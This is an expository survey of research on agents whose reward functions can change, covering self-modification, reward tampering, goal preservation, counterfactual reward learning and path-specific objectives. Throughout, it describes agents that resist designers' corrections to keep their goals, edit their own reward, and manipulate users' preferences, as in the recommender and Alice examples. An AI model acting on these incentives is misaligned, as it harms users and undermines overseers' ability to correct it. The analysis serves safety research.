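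In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the bargain and compares several agents whose goals appear on a screen. One agent pursues the goals currently on the screen and plans as if they will not change. Another maximises whatever utility the screen will show at each later moment, so it has a reason to accept the bargain.

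Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which judges changes to itself by its present utility function will leave that function alone. The proof requires that the agent modify itself only for a strict gain, on the grounds that it would otherwise be going to the effort for nothing. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped this requirement and asked which agents still behave well. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command where a move should go, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. They compare three agents:

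- The hedonistic agent scores each later moment with the function in force at that moment. It makes the change, because no plan can beat the maximum at every step.
- The ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. It sees nothing to gain or lose from the change itself, so it may make the change by accident and play badly afterwards.
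- The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts how its changed self would play. A self that is content with any position would stop trying to win, so the agent leaves its function alone.

They proved that every later version of a realistic agent acts as well, judged by the original function, as the original agent would have. The theorem assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that it fails for agents with bounded rationality. Self-modification can make such an agent's performance worsen exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned.

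The theorem also covers only changes to the function. A chess program that judges the future by its present function, and never changes that function, could still tamper with the board software so that it appears to be winning. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this kind of cheating by giving agents a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined agents that sought reward, goals or correct predictions, but not one that sought knowledge.

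### One changed subscript

Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, leaving out the reward parameters, and let Θ_t be the parameters in force at that step. R(S_t; Θ_t) is then the reward for that state under those parameters. A standard agent that chooses an action at step k, in an episode that ends at step m, maximises the expected value of

the sum over t from k + 1 to m of R(S_t; Θ_t).

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

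the sum over t from k + 1 to m of R(S_t; Θ_k).

The two sums differ only in the subscript on Θ. An action can raise the first sum by improving later states or by changing later parameters, but it can raise the second only by improving later states, because Θ_k is already set when the agent chooses.

In the grid, a standard agent does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything. The reward function in force at the start rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, so it gives that outcome only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 for collecting the rocks alone. An agent that judges outcomes by this initial function therefore has no incentive to edit the tiles.

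As a side effect, the new objective can make the agent change plans partway through. At step k it scores plans with Θ_k, and at the next step with Θ_{k+1}, so if the parameters have changed, the plan it was following may no longer be the best one. In effect, each step could belong to a different agent with its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that carries rocks into the goal area while both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then has to carry the rocks out again to make space for diamonds when only diamonds count.

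Designers could not prevent this just by telling the agent to always use its first reward function, Θ_1. The agent would have to store Θ_1 and act on its current copy, so the problem would return whenever that copy changed.

The objective also doesn't specify what the agent should assume about its own later actions, and the agent has to assume something to predict the later states. The two natural assumptions are that its later selves will follow whatever reward function they have then, and that they will follow the present one. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that makes the first assumption TI-considering and one that makes the second TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

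### The agent that plans for its change of aim

A TI-considering agent plans backwards:

1. It starts with the last action of the episode. For every state and every setting of the parameters that could then be in force, it works out which action would be best by those parameters.
2. It moves back one step and does the same, using the answers from the first calculation to predict what its later self will do.
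3. It continues in this way until it reaches the present, where it picks the action that leads to the best future by the present parameters.

In the grid, the agent can predict what its later self would collect under each of the four possible settings. The table gives the reward per step once the later self has arranged the objects to suit its own reward function.

| Setting in force later | What the later self gathers | Reward the later self receives | Score by the function at the start |
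|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Both at +1 | Everything | 3 | 1 |
| Both at −1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The user's (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | One diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses by the values in the third column, so it edits the tiles. The TI-considering agent uses the last column, so it leaves its parameters unchanged and gathers rocks. It ranks the user's correction lowest of the four outcomes because the correction would produce a later self that works against its present one.

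In the diagram, this comes from the path that runs from the agent's action to the next parameters, then to its next action, and then through the state of the grid to the reward. In direct learning, a path through one of the agent's own later actions meant that the agent could only want better information. That rule applies when the later action serves the same objective. Here it may serve a different one, so the diagram has to treat it as another agent's action, and the present agent has a control incentive over that other agent's objective.

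The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals for this reason. This tendency is useful if the agent already has the right reward function, because the agent will protect it from accidents and intruders. But if the function is wrong, the agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

The trait also causes trouble for agents that are supposed to learn what to value, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that if such learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) traces the problem to a conflict between following current values and learning future ones, which gives the agent a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong also presents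 an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

### The agent that ignores its change of aim

A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent because it plans as if all its later actions will serve the current reward function, whatever happens to the parameters. At the start, it expects to gather two rocks under any of the four settings, and it scores each of those futures at 2. It therefore has no reason to change the parameters or protect them.

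We need two diagrams to describe this agent. The first shows what really happens: the agent's later actions depend on its later parameters, just as they do for the TI-considering agent. The agent chooses its actions using the second diagram, which omits this dependence and so has no path from the later parameters to the reward. This removes the control incentive.

The agent neither seeks nor avoids the user. It heads for the rocks and will walk over the user tile if that is the shortest way. The user's parameters then take effect, and it turns to the diamond. Everitt and colleagues find that the TI-ignoring agent ends up gathering diamonds while the TI-considering one gathers rocks. But this depends on where the tiles lie. If the user tile were out of the way, the TI-ignoring agent would never go there and would gather rocks too. It would also cross a parameter tile just as readily on its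 way to the rocks, even though that might leave it with a reward function nobody intended.

In one passage, *Universal agents and utility functions* also calls this type of agent so flawed as to be almost useless, because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably will not take. The objection is fair when the agent's function is right, since the agent could waste half a day moving rocks that it will later have to move back. When the function is wrong, the same failure to anticipate its own later behavior lets the user step in. Which agent is preferable therefore depends on how much the designers trust the function they started with.

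Designers may also get one type of agent when they wanted the other. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm can determine which type they get. SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. The estimates can therefore reflect the effects of a changed reward function, and the agent may become TI-considering. Q-learning instead uses the action that currently looks best, whether or not the agent takes it, which tends to produce a TI-ignoring agent.

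### The three assumptions

These results depend on how the reward function is connected to the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about it:

- Private: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if other parties can read the agent's code and will sign a contract only with an agent that has a certain reward function.
- Uninformative: later reward functions tell the agent nothing useful about the state of the world. This fails if the users raise the reward for diamonds whenever they hear of a new mine, because the number would then be a tip about where to dig.
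- State-based: the reward for a state depends on that state and on the function doing the scoring, and not on which function will be in force by then. A rule that paid the agent for having a high diamond parameter would break this.

Under all three assumptions, the TI-considering agent's only reason to influence its later reward functions is to steer its own later actions. Without the first assumption, the agent could also use those functions to influence other people. Without the second, it could also use them to gather information, and without the third, to collect reward directly.

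The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, given only the private and state-based assumptions. Whether its later reward functions are informative makes no difference, because the agent does not predict them when it plans and so cannot plan to learn from them.

The assumptions are reasonable for a few numbers stored in a computer, but they are harder to defend for a person, because her preferences affect what she does whether or not an assistant acts on them.

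### Freezing a model of the user

*Agent Incentives* adapts the idea to a recommender system, which has no parameter tile to read. In its example, the system chooses a series of posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has a control incentive over the opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

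The remedy is to train a model of the user's preferences separately, freeze it, and only then train the recommender. The recommender's reward is the number of clicks the model predicts for its posts, not the number of real clicks. Changing the user's opinions doesn't change the prediction, so the recommender can't use it to raise its reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, which it does by choosing posts that the model predicts the user would like.

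The remedy works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the designers train it on records of people who have scrolled through long series of posts, it may learn that nine angry posts make a click on the tenth more likely. The recommender could then still manipulate users by showing them the nine to get a click on the tenth. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. That should remove the effect, but it would also remove harmless ones, such as a reader enjoying the second part of a story only after reading the first.

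Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, group the frozen preference model with current-reward-function optimisation. In both, the agent evaluates its plans as if something it could influence will stay the same. They recommend this shortcut when the designers can record the present state and expect it to change relatively little.

An agent with a frozen model relies on one snapshot, taken when the designers trained the model. The model never changes while the agent runs, so the agent has no change of aim to consider or ignore. But it keeps serving the user as she was at training until the designers train another model. A current-reward-function agent takes a new snapshot at each step, so it keeps up with changes, including ones it has caused.

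To show the effect of renewing the snapshot, Farquhar and colleagues use an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way round and would get 10 for taking the short path, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could barge them into the river. If it plans as if the person will stay where they are, it has nothing to gain from barging and takes the long way. In one version, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. It then plans again with the person in the river, and takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant that renewed its snapshot of Alice would not set out to soothe her, but if something it said happened to soothe her, it would start helping her order fast food.

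### Is a snapshot a smaller assumption?

This view does not require the person to have a true value behind their present one, or the present one to last. The agent cannot change the function it uses to score its current decision, because that function is already in place. The view requires a fixed value only in the sense that a definite reward function exists at each moment, and in practice the agent must be able to read that function.

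That is easy for a computer program whose reward function is code that returns a number for any state. It is harder for a person, because the agent has to score every future it imagines and nobody has a ready answer for all of them. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study sometimes reversed their own choice between two kidney patients, which is a much smaller question than how a life should go. A designer who recorded such a person's preferences on Monday and again on Thursday might get two different reward functions, and couldn't tell from the functions themselves which one to use.

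The agent needs only some reward function, so this design runs even if the person has no definite value. A model fitted to someone's clicks returns a number for every post, whether or not the person has any settled taste in posts. The agent then pursues whatever function the measurement happened to produce with complete confidence, whereas a direct learner would have spread its probability over several candidates. The designers assume the person has a definite value when they say that serving this function amounts to serving the person.

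Although the agent's objective contains no hidden human value, designers usually rely on one to explain why the objective should work. Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function and acknowledge that they are tacitly assuming this function captures what people want from the agent. In the model that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use to combine the designs, the first implemented function depends on the intended one, and each later version depends on both the intended function and the version before it. Explaining why gathering rocks is a failure also requires the hidden value, because the TI-considering agent does perfectly well by the function it was given.

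A defender could give up the fixed intended task and say that the present reward function has authority just because it is the user's, much as a doctor needs a patient's consent today whatever the patient may want next year. This assumes less, but it makes it harder to explain why visiting the user tile corrects the agent while walking across the parameter tiles corrupts it. Both replace one reward function with another, and a TI-ignoring agent treats them alike.

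The defender would have to distinguish them by who made the change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the source of a change to separate correction from tampering and accident. This is enough in the grid, because the user sets the parameters in one case and the agent sets them in the other. Alice's request for fast food is less clear. She makes it herself and means it, but she might not have made it if the assistant had not calmed her down first.

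## Third view: judge outcomes by what the person would have wanted without the agent

On the third view, Alice's assistant should predict what she would have wanted if it had not calmed her down, and score every outcome by that prediction. It should treat her actual request for fast food only as evidence of what she would have wanted.

### Why use a counterfactual value

A direct learner depends on a likelihood that no data can correct. It is easier to learn what a person would have said under other conditions. Doctors estimate how patients would have fared without a drug by looking at patients who did not take it. An assistant could similarly learn how people's requests develop when nobody soothes them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer then doesn't have to specify a likelihood, provided that the causes behind the person's reward function are stable, can be learned, and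 work the same way with and without the agent's interference.

The view also allows for changes in what a person wants. If Alice would have come to like fast food on her own as she got older, the assistant accepts the change, whereas an assistant with a fixed model of her preferences would not. An agent that expects such changes can prepare for several possible future reward functions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it more careful about side effects than a TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if the current reward function will last.

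The agent also cannot change the standard for judging outcomes, because nothing it does to the actual Alice affects what she would have wanted if it had behaved differently.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that contains a reward function. Designers might tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because it can open the envelope or question the writer but cannot change what the writer wrote.

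If they instead tell the agent to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

Designers could also tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if the agent had never been turned on. This objective is also uninfluenceable. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would otherwise have written.

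The last instruction gives people the extra hour to make up their minds and still prevents the agent from influencing the result. Its drawback is that nobody ever writes the message the agent needs. The actual message is good evidence of the counterfactual one if the agent doesn't interfere with the writer, but the evidence gets worse the more it interferes. An agent that is uncertain about the counterfactual message therefore has a reason to leave the writer alone, while one that can already predict it does not.

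### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy shows what happens when the agent chooses the actions. The other shows what would have happened if a fixed baseline policy had chosen them. The reward at each step takes the state from the first copy and the reward function from the second. If S_t is the actual state and Θ̃_t stands for the parameters that the baseline would have led to by step t, the agent maximises the expected value of

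the sum over t of R(S_t; Θ̃_t).

No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the counterfactual parameters Θ̃_t. The agent can still affect the actual parameters. But suppose the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions hold. Then, as with the data in direct learning, the agent's only possible reason to affect the actual parameters is to make them better evidence of the counterfactual ones.

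In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues use a baseline that walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has explored the grid knows what happens on the user tile, so it can predict that the baseline would have led to rewards of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent then gathers the diamond. It gains nothing by editing the parameter tiles and does not need to visit the user.

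The result depends on the baseline. In this grid, the user corrects the parameters only when the agent comes by. If the designers had chosen a baseline policy in which the agent stands still, the parameters would have kept their starting values, and the agent would gather rocks.

### A formula for any learning process

Armstrong and colleagues give a general recipe that turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. It starts with the original rule, which assigns probabilities P(R | h) to reward functions after each complete history h, and with a baseline policy b. For each environment μ, the designer works out

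P_b(R | μ) = the sum over all h of P(h | b, μ) × P(R | h).

In words, the designer imagines the baseline running in that environment from start to finish, notes which reward function the original rule would have arrived at after each possible history, and averages the results. The agent then weights the environments by its current beliefs:

P(R | h) for the new process = the sum over all μ of P_b(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

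This has the form that defines an uninfluenceable process, because the agent's actual policy does not appear in P_b(R | μ).

In the example of the child who asks a parent for career advice, the original rule had no consistent answer for the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the baseline is "ask the mother", the banker's function B is right in that environment, whatever the child does. If the baseline is to choose a parent by tossing a coin, B and the doctor's function D each have a probability of one half there. Suppose all four pairs of answers were equally likely at the start. Under the coin-toss baseline, a child who then heard "banker" from the mother would be only 75% confident of B, because the father might have said "doctor" and the coin might have picked him.

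The recipe also fixes the chess example, in which the agent could swap its two reward functions before a coin toss and then play to lose. Under a baseline that leaves the functions alone, heads always means white should win. As long as the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps the functions, the agent gains nothing by swapping.

However, the recipe takes the original rule as given. If that rule always returns a function that counts the teacher's smiles, the new rule does too.

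### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the recipe on a version of the career example in a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with money one square above it and a stethoscope one square below. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and the first answer it gets determines its reward function. Reward function B gives 10 for reaching the money, and D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 per turn. If the agent asks nobody, the original rule gives each function a probability of one half. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

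The experiment compared a standard agent, which used the original rule, with a counterfactual agent, whose baseline was to walk east three times. That baseline reaches the mother and then hits the wall, so the counterfactual agent's correct reward function is the one the mother would name. Both agents trained by Q-learning, with a 10% exploration rate and at most ten steps per episode, and the training was repeated 1,000 times in each setting. The table shows the reward, according to the mother's answer, of the best policy each agent learned.

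| What the agent believes beforehand | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Goes straight to the money without asking | −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does what she says | 5.0 |
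| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say. It walks to her and back anyway, because the original rule makes it certain of B only after it has asked. The trip takes five turns instead of one.

In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking either. Half its weight therefore stays on B, and it expects taking the money to earn half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Under the function that both parents would have named, it earns nothing for the money and still loses 0.1 for the move.

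In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects 5.2. It earns that on average when the parents agree, which happens half the time, but when they disagree it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother.

Some of these failures count more against the original rule than others. In the third setting, the standard agent does badly only because the experimenters chose asking the mother as the baseline. If they had chosen asking the father, both agents would have asked him and earned 5.2. The pointless trip and the refusal to ask are more serious. The trip is worse than going straight to the money under both functions, and the refusal is a failure under any baseline in which the agent asks a parent. But if the baseline were to ask nobody, the counterfactual agent would put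 equal weight on B and D, and it too would take the money when both parents would have said "doctor".

### Path-specific objectives

A counterfactual reward function deals with only one variable, the reward function itself. Farquhar and colleagues extend the approach to any variable that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a variable delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A variable is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. It is subtle if designers cannot simply reward the right values of it. There may be no right ordering of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The law may forbid rewarding it, as with the price of an asset. If the variable implements the reward function, changing it may also remove the penalty for the change. Designers may also want to keep roles separate,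 as when judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

Their method divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. A path-specific objective then counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through Z. The agent scores a possible action as follows:

1. It assumes a policy for its own later actions, so that only the present action remains to be chosen.
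2. It works out how Z would develop if it took a fixed default action now.
3. It works out how S would develop if it took the action under consideration, with Z following the course from the second step.
4. It adds up the rewards for this combination.

In Alice's case, Z could be her concern about her health. The assistant would judge a plan to soothe her and order burgers by how satisfied she would be with the burgers if she were as worried as she would have been without the soothing.

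The proof that this removes the control incentive has two steps. The first is to delete every arrow in the diagram from an action or from S to a later value of Z. No path then runs from the agent's action to Z, so by the path rule an agent that maximises reward in the altered diagram has no control incentive over Z. The second is to show that the path-specific score equals the ordinary expected reward in the altered diagram, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. An agent trained on the score therefore chooses the same actions as a standard agent would in a world where its actions could not affect Z.

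Farquhar and colleagues go further than the two-copy design by dropping the assumption that the variable is private and allowing arrows from Z to S. This difference matters for people. If a worried Alice would throw the burgers away, the assistant has to include that in its prediction.

### An earlier version and a coin

Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* had already formalised the idea for a single decision, crediting it to Chris Olah. In this version, the channel behaves as it would under the agent's own policy, and the agent looks for a policy it could not improve if the channel's behaviour stayed fixed.

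A commenter found a side effect of the formula. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 1 if they don't, and otherwise each is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 1.5 on average. But the formula draws the state of the button independently of the coin the agent saw. It scores the sensible policy at 0.75 and a policy of always making paperclips at 1, so the agent always makes paperclips.

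The commenters disagree about whether this is a fault. One replies that the coin matters only through the button, so an agent meant to ignore the effect through the button should ignore the coin too. The other wants an agent that reacts to signs that people are about to shut it down, without trying to influence whether they do. For an assistant, the second aim seems better. If Alice's doctor has just given her a serious warning, the assistant should expect her to worry more, but it should not try to change how much she worries. The objective of Farquhar and colleagues allows this when the agent forecasts Z from the present state of the world, which includes the warning.

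### Filling in the natural course

To use a path-specific objective, designers need values for the delicate variable that do not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get them.

| Method | Values used for the delicate variable | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those it would take if a trusted default policy ran from now on | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
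| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how it usually changes | They know its usual course but cannot simulate the system |
| Fixed state | Its present value | They can record it and expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the others approximations of it. If the designers instead use the values that the agent's own policy would produce, the result is the standard objective, with its control incentive.

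Their main example is the ice-cream agent, with a person standing on the short path. These are its options in full:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent gets a reward of 10 by barging and then taking the short way. To measure how bad this is, Farquhar and colleagues also compute a fuller score that subtracts 11 for barging, so the standard agent scores −1. An agent that holds the person's position fixed gets 1 on both scores. If that agent acts at random 10% of the time, its reward averages 1.43, because it sometimes barges by accident, and its fuller score averages 0.9.

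Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers who could write down the penalty of 11 would not need the method. They intend it for variables such as political beliefs, for which nobody knows what penalty to write.

The choice between the three methods would matter if the person were about to finish a phone call and walk away. An agent that holds their position fixed would still take the long way for a reward of 1. An agent that forecasts their position under a harmless default could wait a moment and then take the short way for 10. Neither agent would have a reason to barge or to pull someone out of the river, since the objective removes both harmful and helpful incentives to influence the delicate variable.

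### Earlier designs as special cases

Many earlier proposals fit this scheme once we identify the delicate variable and what replaces it. A counterfactual reward function treats the reward parameters as delicate and uses a policy baseline. Current-reward-function optimisation and the frozen preference model use a fixed state. In decoupled approval, people rate a different action from the one the agent takes. This amounts to a policy baseline whose default action is another random draw from the agent's own policy.

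Farquhar and colleagues also include a method that rotates a population of agents through different environments, so that the agent that changes some users is usually not the one that benefits. They class this as a restricted policy baseline. The method weakens the control incentive but doesn't remove it, because each agent returns to the same environment every few steps.

A later training method uses the same path rule but needs no counterfactual. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent learns from the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that when the agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the next state and over the current step's reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An agent trained this way gains nothing from changes in a person's preferences by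 next month, and its designers do not need to know how those preferences would have changed without the agent. But the agent can still gain from approval of the current step, and it may be able to influence the overseer who gives that approval.

### Why experiments cannot measure the objective

An experiment can measure an ordinary effect by trying the action on some people and the default on others, then comparing the results. It usually cannot measure a path-specific effect. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that the problem arises whenever the action affects a variable that in turn affects the reward along two paths, one that the objective counts and one that it ignores. Calculating the score then requires the variable's value under the action for one path and its value under the default for the other, but no person is ever in both conditions.

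A hypothetical meal-planning app can send its users message A or message B. After either message, half of them cook and half order takeaway. People develop a taste for whichever they do, and they are satisfied when their meals match their taste, so everyone ends up satisfied. The designers treat taste as delicate and B as the default, so they have to score message A by judging the meals people would eat after A against the tastes they would have developed after B.

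If the same people cook after both messages, the meals and tastes always match, and A gets a perfect score. If the people who cook after A are exactly those who would have ordered after B, the meals and tastes never match, and A scores zero. A trial that sends each user one message cannot distinguish these cases, because in both, half of each group cooks and everybody is satisfied. Sending each user both messages in turn does not help, because the first message has already changed their taste.

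Effects within a single time step are an exception. In a simulation, designers can also replay the same user with each message. For real people, they must make assumptions about how a person's responses to different actions are related, and milder assumptions may yield only upper and lower bounds. An inaccurate estimate still removes the control incentive, because the agent cannot affect the estimate, but the agent then serves preferences the person would not have had even without it.

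### What counts as doing nothing

The usual baseline is inaction. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the ways their reward function might develop, compared with always taking a "no-operation" action. They acknowledge that this action can be hard to identify in practice, and advise more caution about influence in those cases.

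The same difficulty arises in research on side effects, where designers penalise an agent for leaving the world different from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent escapes the penalty for any damage that inaction would also have caused. For example, a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so an agent driving it would not be penalised for crashing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

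Designers also have to decide when the counterfactual begins. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes an inaction baseline, which imagines that the agent has done nothing since the start, from a stepwise one, which imagines that it does nothing from the previous step on. With an inaction baseline, an agent may collect its reward and then undo its own work to bring the world back towards the baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that it may do so regardless of the harm this causes.

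An agent with a counterfactual reward function has no direct motive of this kind, because it takes its standard from the baseline but is not penalized for differences from it. The baseline's starting point still determines whom the agent serves. Armstrong and colleagues run their baseline from the beginning, so after ten years Alice's assistant would serve an Alice who had never had it and whose life might have little in common with the actual Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues forecast from the present, so their agent serves someone close to the actual Alice but takes whatever it has already done to her as given.

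Even for a recommender system, it is unclear what inaction would be, since the system has to show its users something. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define natural preference changes as those that would happen if a person could see and process all the available content and fully controlled how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a recommender that picks items at random, which at least removes the system's own choices. But people without a recommender ask friends or go to a newspaper they trust, so random items may push their tastes in a different direction.

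### What takes the place of a fixed value

The third view gives up two of the claims that "a fixed value" can cover. The person's actual value may change over time, and the agent may be able to change it, because the agent scores outcomes by the value the person would have had without the agent. The remaining claim, that there is a definite value to find, is now about the person as they would have been without the agent. This claim need not hold in full, because the formula of Armstrong and colleagues averages over possible histories and so can return a mixture of reward functions. But each history has to end in something that the original rule can turn into a reward function. If a person has no view on a question until someone asks, the baseline must specify who asks and how, and different specifications may produce different values.

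The designers also need a causal model of the person. For a parameter tile, the agent can learn this model by watching how the user changes the numbers. Preferences are harder to model because nobody observes them directly. A designer might follow the 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues, who train a neural network on records of what a system showed its users and what the users chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed choice model turns these into predicted choices, which the designers can check against the real ones. To estimate how another recommender would affect users, they predict a choice, add it to the history and repeat.

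They trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network then predicted how the preferences of a group of 1,000 simulated users would develop under a random recommender, and the prediction resembled how those preferences actually developed. They could check this only because they had programmed the users' preferences. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways, which could take much more data to learn.

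Like a direct learner's likelihood, the assumed choice model links hidden preferences to visible behaviour. The counterfactual design therefore avoids having to specify a likelihood only when the agent can read the reward function directly, for example from a tile or a message in an envelope. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could predict behaviour without modelling preferences, but the agent would then know what Alice would have ordered without knowing what she would have wanted.

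Finally, the designers need a reason to give the baseline authority. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a baseline chosen to have little influence may be a good guide to what an unmanipulated user wants. This treats the baseline as evidence of something that looks much like the hidden value of the first view. The 2022 study gives a more modest reason. Its designers do not know which preference changes are good, so they name a few they trust and treat large departures from those as suspect. They do not have to claim that the baseline is right, but their method will also penalise some changes that would have been good for the person.

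Neither reason shows that a person's wants are better when they develop without the agent. Without an assistant, Alice would still have seen advertisements for fast food, and if those had made her want burgers, an assistant acting on that counterfactual want would order them.

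## Fourth view: there is no fixed value behind the feedback

On each of the other views, the assistant looks for something definite about Alice: a hidden value, her present reward function, or the one she would have had without the assistant. Critics doubt that there is anything definite to find. They give three independent arguments: that people's values change, that people partly create their values when someone asks about them, and that nobody could recover a value from behaviour even if it existed.

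### A model in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues begin with the plain fact that people want different things at different times. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The person has a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. It can change at each step, and the AI system's actions can affect the change.
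- Each possible cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ.

Each reward function can score any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can now judge a future in which she contentedly eats fast food, and in that future she can judge her earlier refusals to eat it.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person in cognitive state θ. On this definition, reward functions will almost certainly change, because the method is unlikely to give the same result for the same person 80 years apart. R_θ can also reflect more than the person's preferences. For example, a reward-learning method may infer from a weak chess player's blunders that the player wants to lose.

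A cognitive state θ is reachable if it has some chance of occurring under at least one policy. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, regardless of the person's actual cognitive state at that step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ.

Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original scepticism. His two reward functions give these scores per step:

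| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Sceptical Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he later comes to believe them, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

A change in Bob's reward function does not by itself make a case ambiguous. If Bob came to dislike conspiracy theories twice as much, doing nothing would remain the best policy. But the definition counts a reward function even if Bob could acquire it only through the system's meddling. Calling the case ambiguous therefore implies only that someone has to decide whether converted Bob deserves a say, because the reward functions don't settle it.

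### Is there one true function behind the changing ones?

A single true reward function for Bob would have to represent what he wants overall, across all the people he might become. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a correct way to combine those selves, but they don't claim to have shown that there is none. They claim more firmly that nobody could recover such a function, because either the learning method would have to correct for every bias in Bob's feedback or Bob would have to give unbiased feedback. They accept that some of the apparent change in people's reward functions may come from measuring a stable one badly, but the designer would still have to deal with several functions that disagree.

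They draw on a long philosophical debate about choices that change the chooser. By their account, Derek Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives from no particular moment, and concluded that this isn't possible in practice because every evaluation takes place at some time. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that choices that change the chooser have no rational basis. Richard Pettigrew replied in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person can choose by using a weighted average of their different selves' utility functions.

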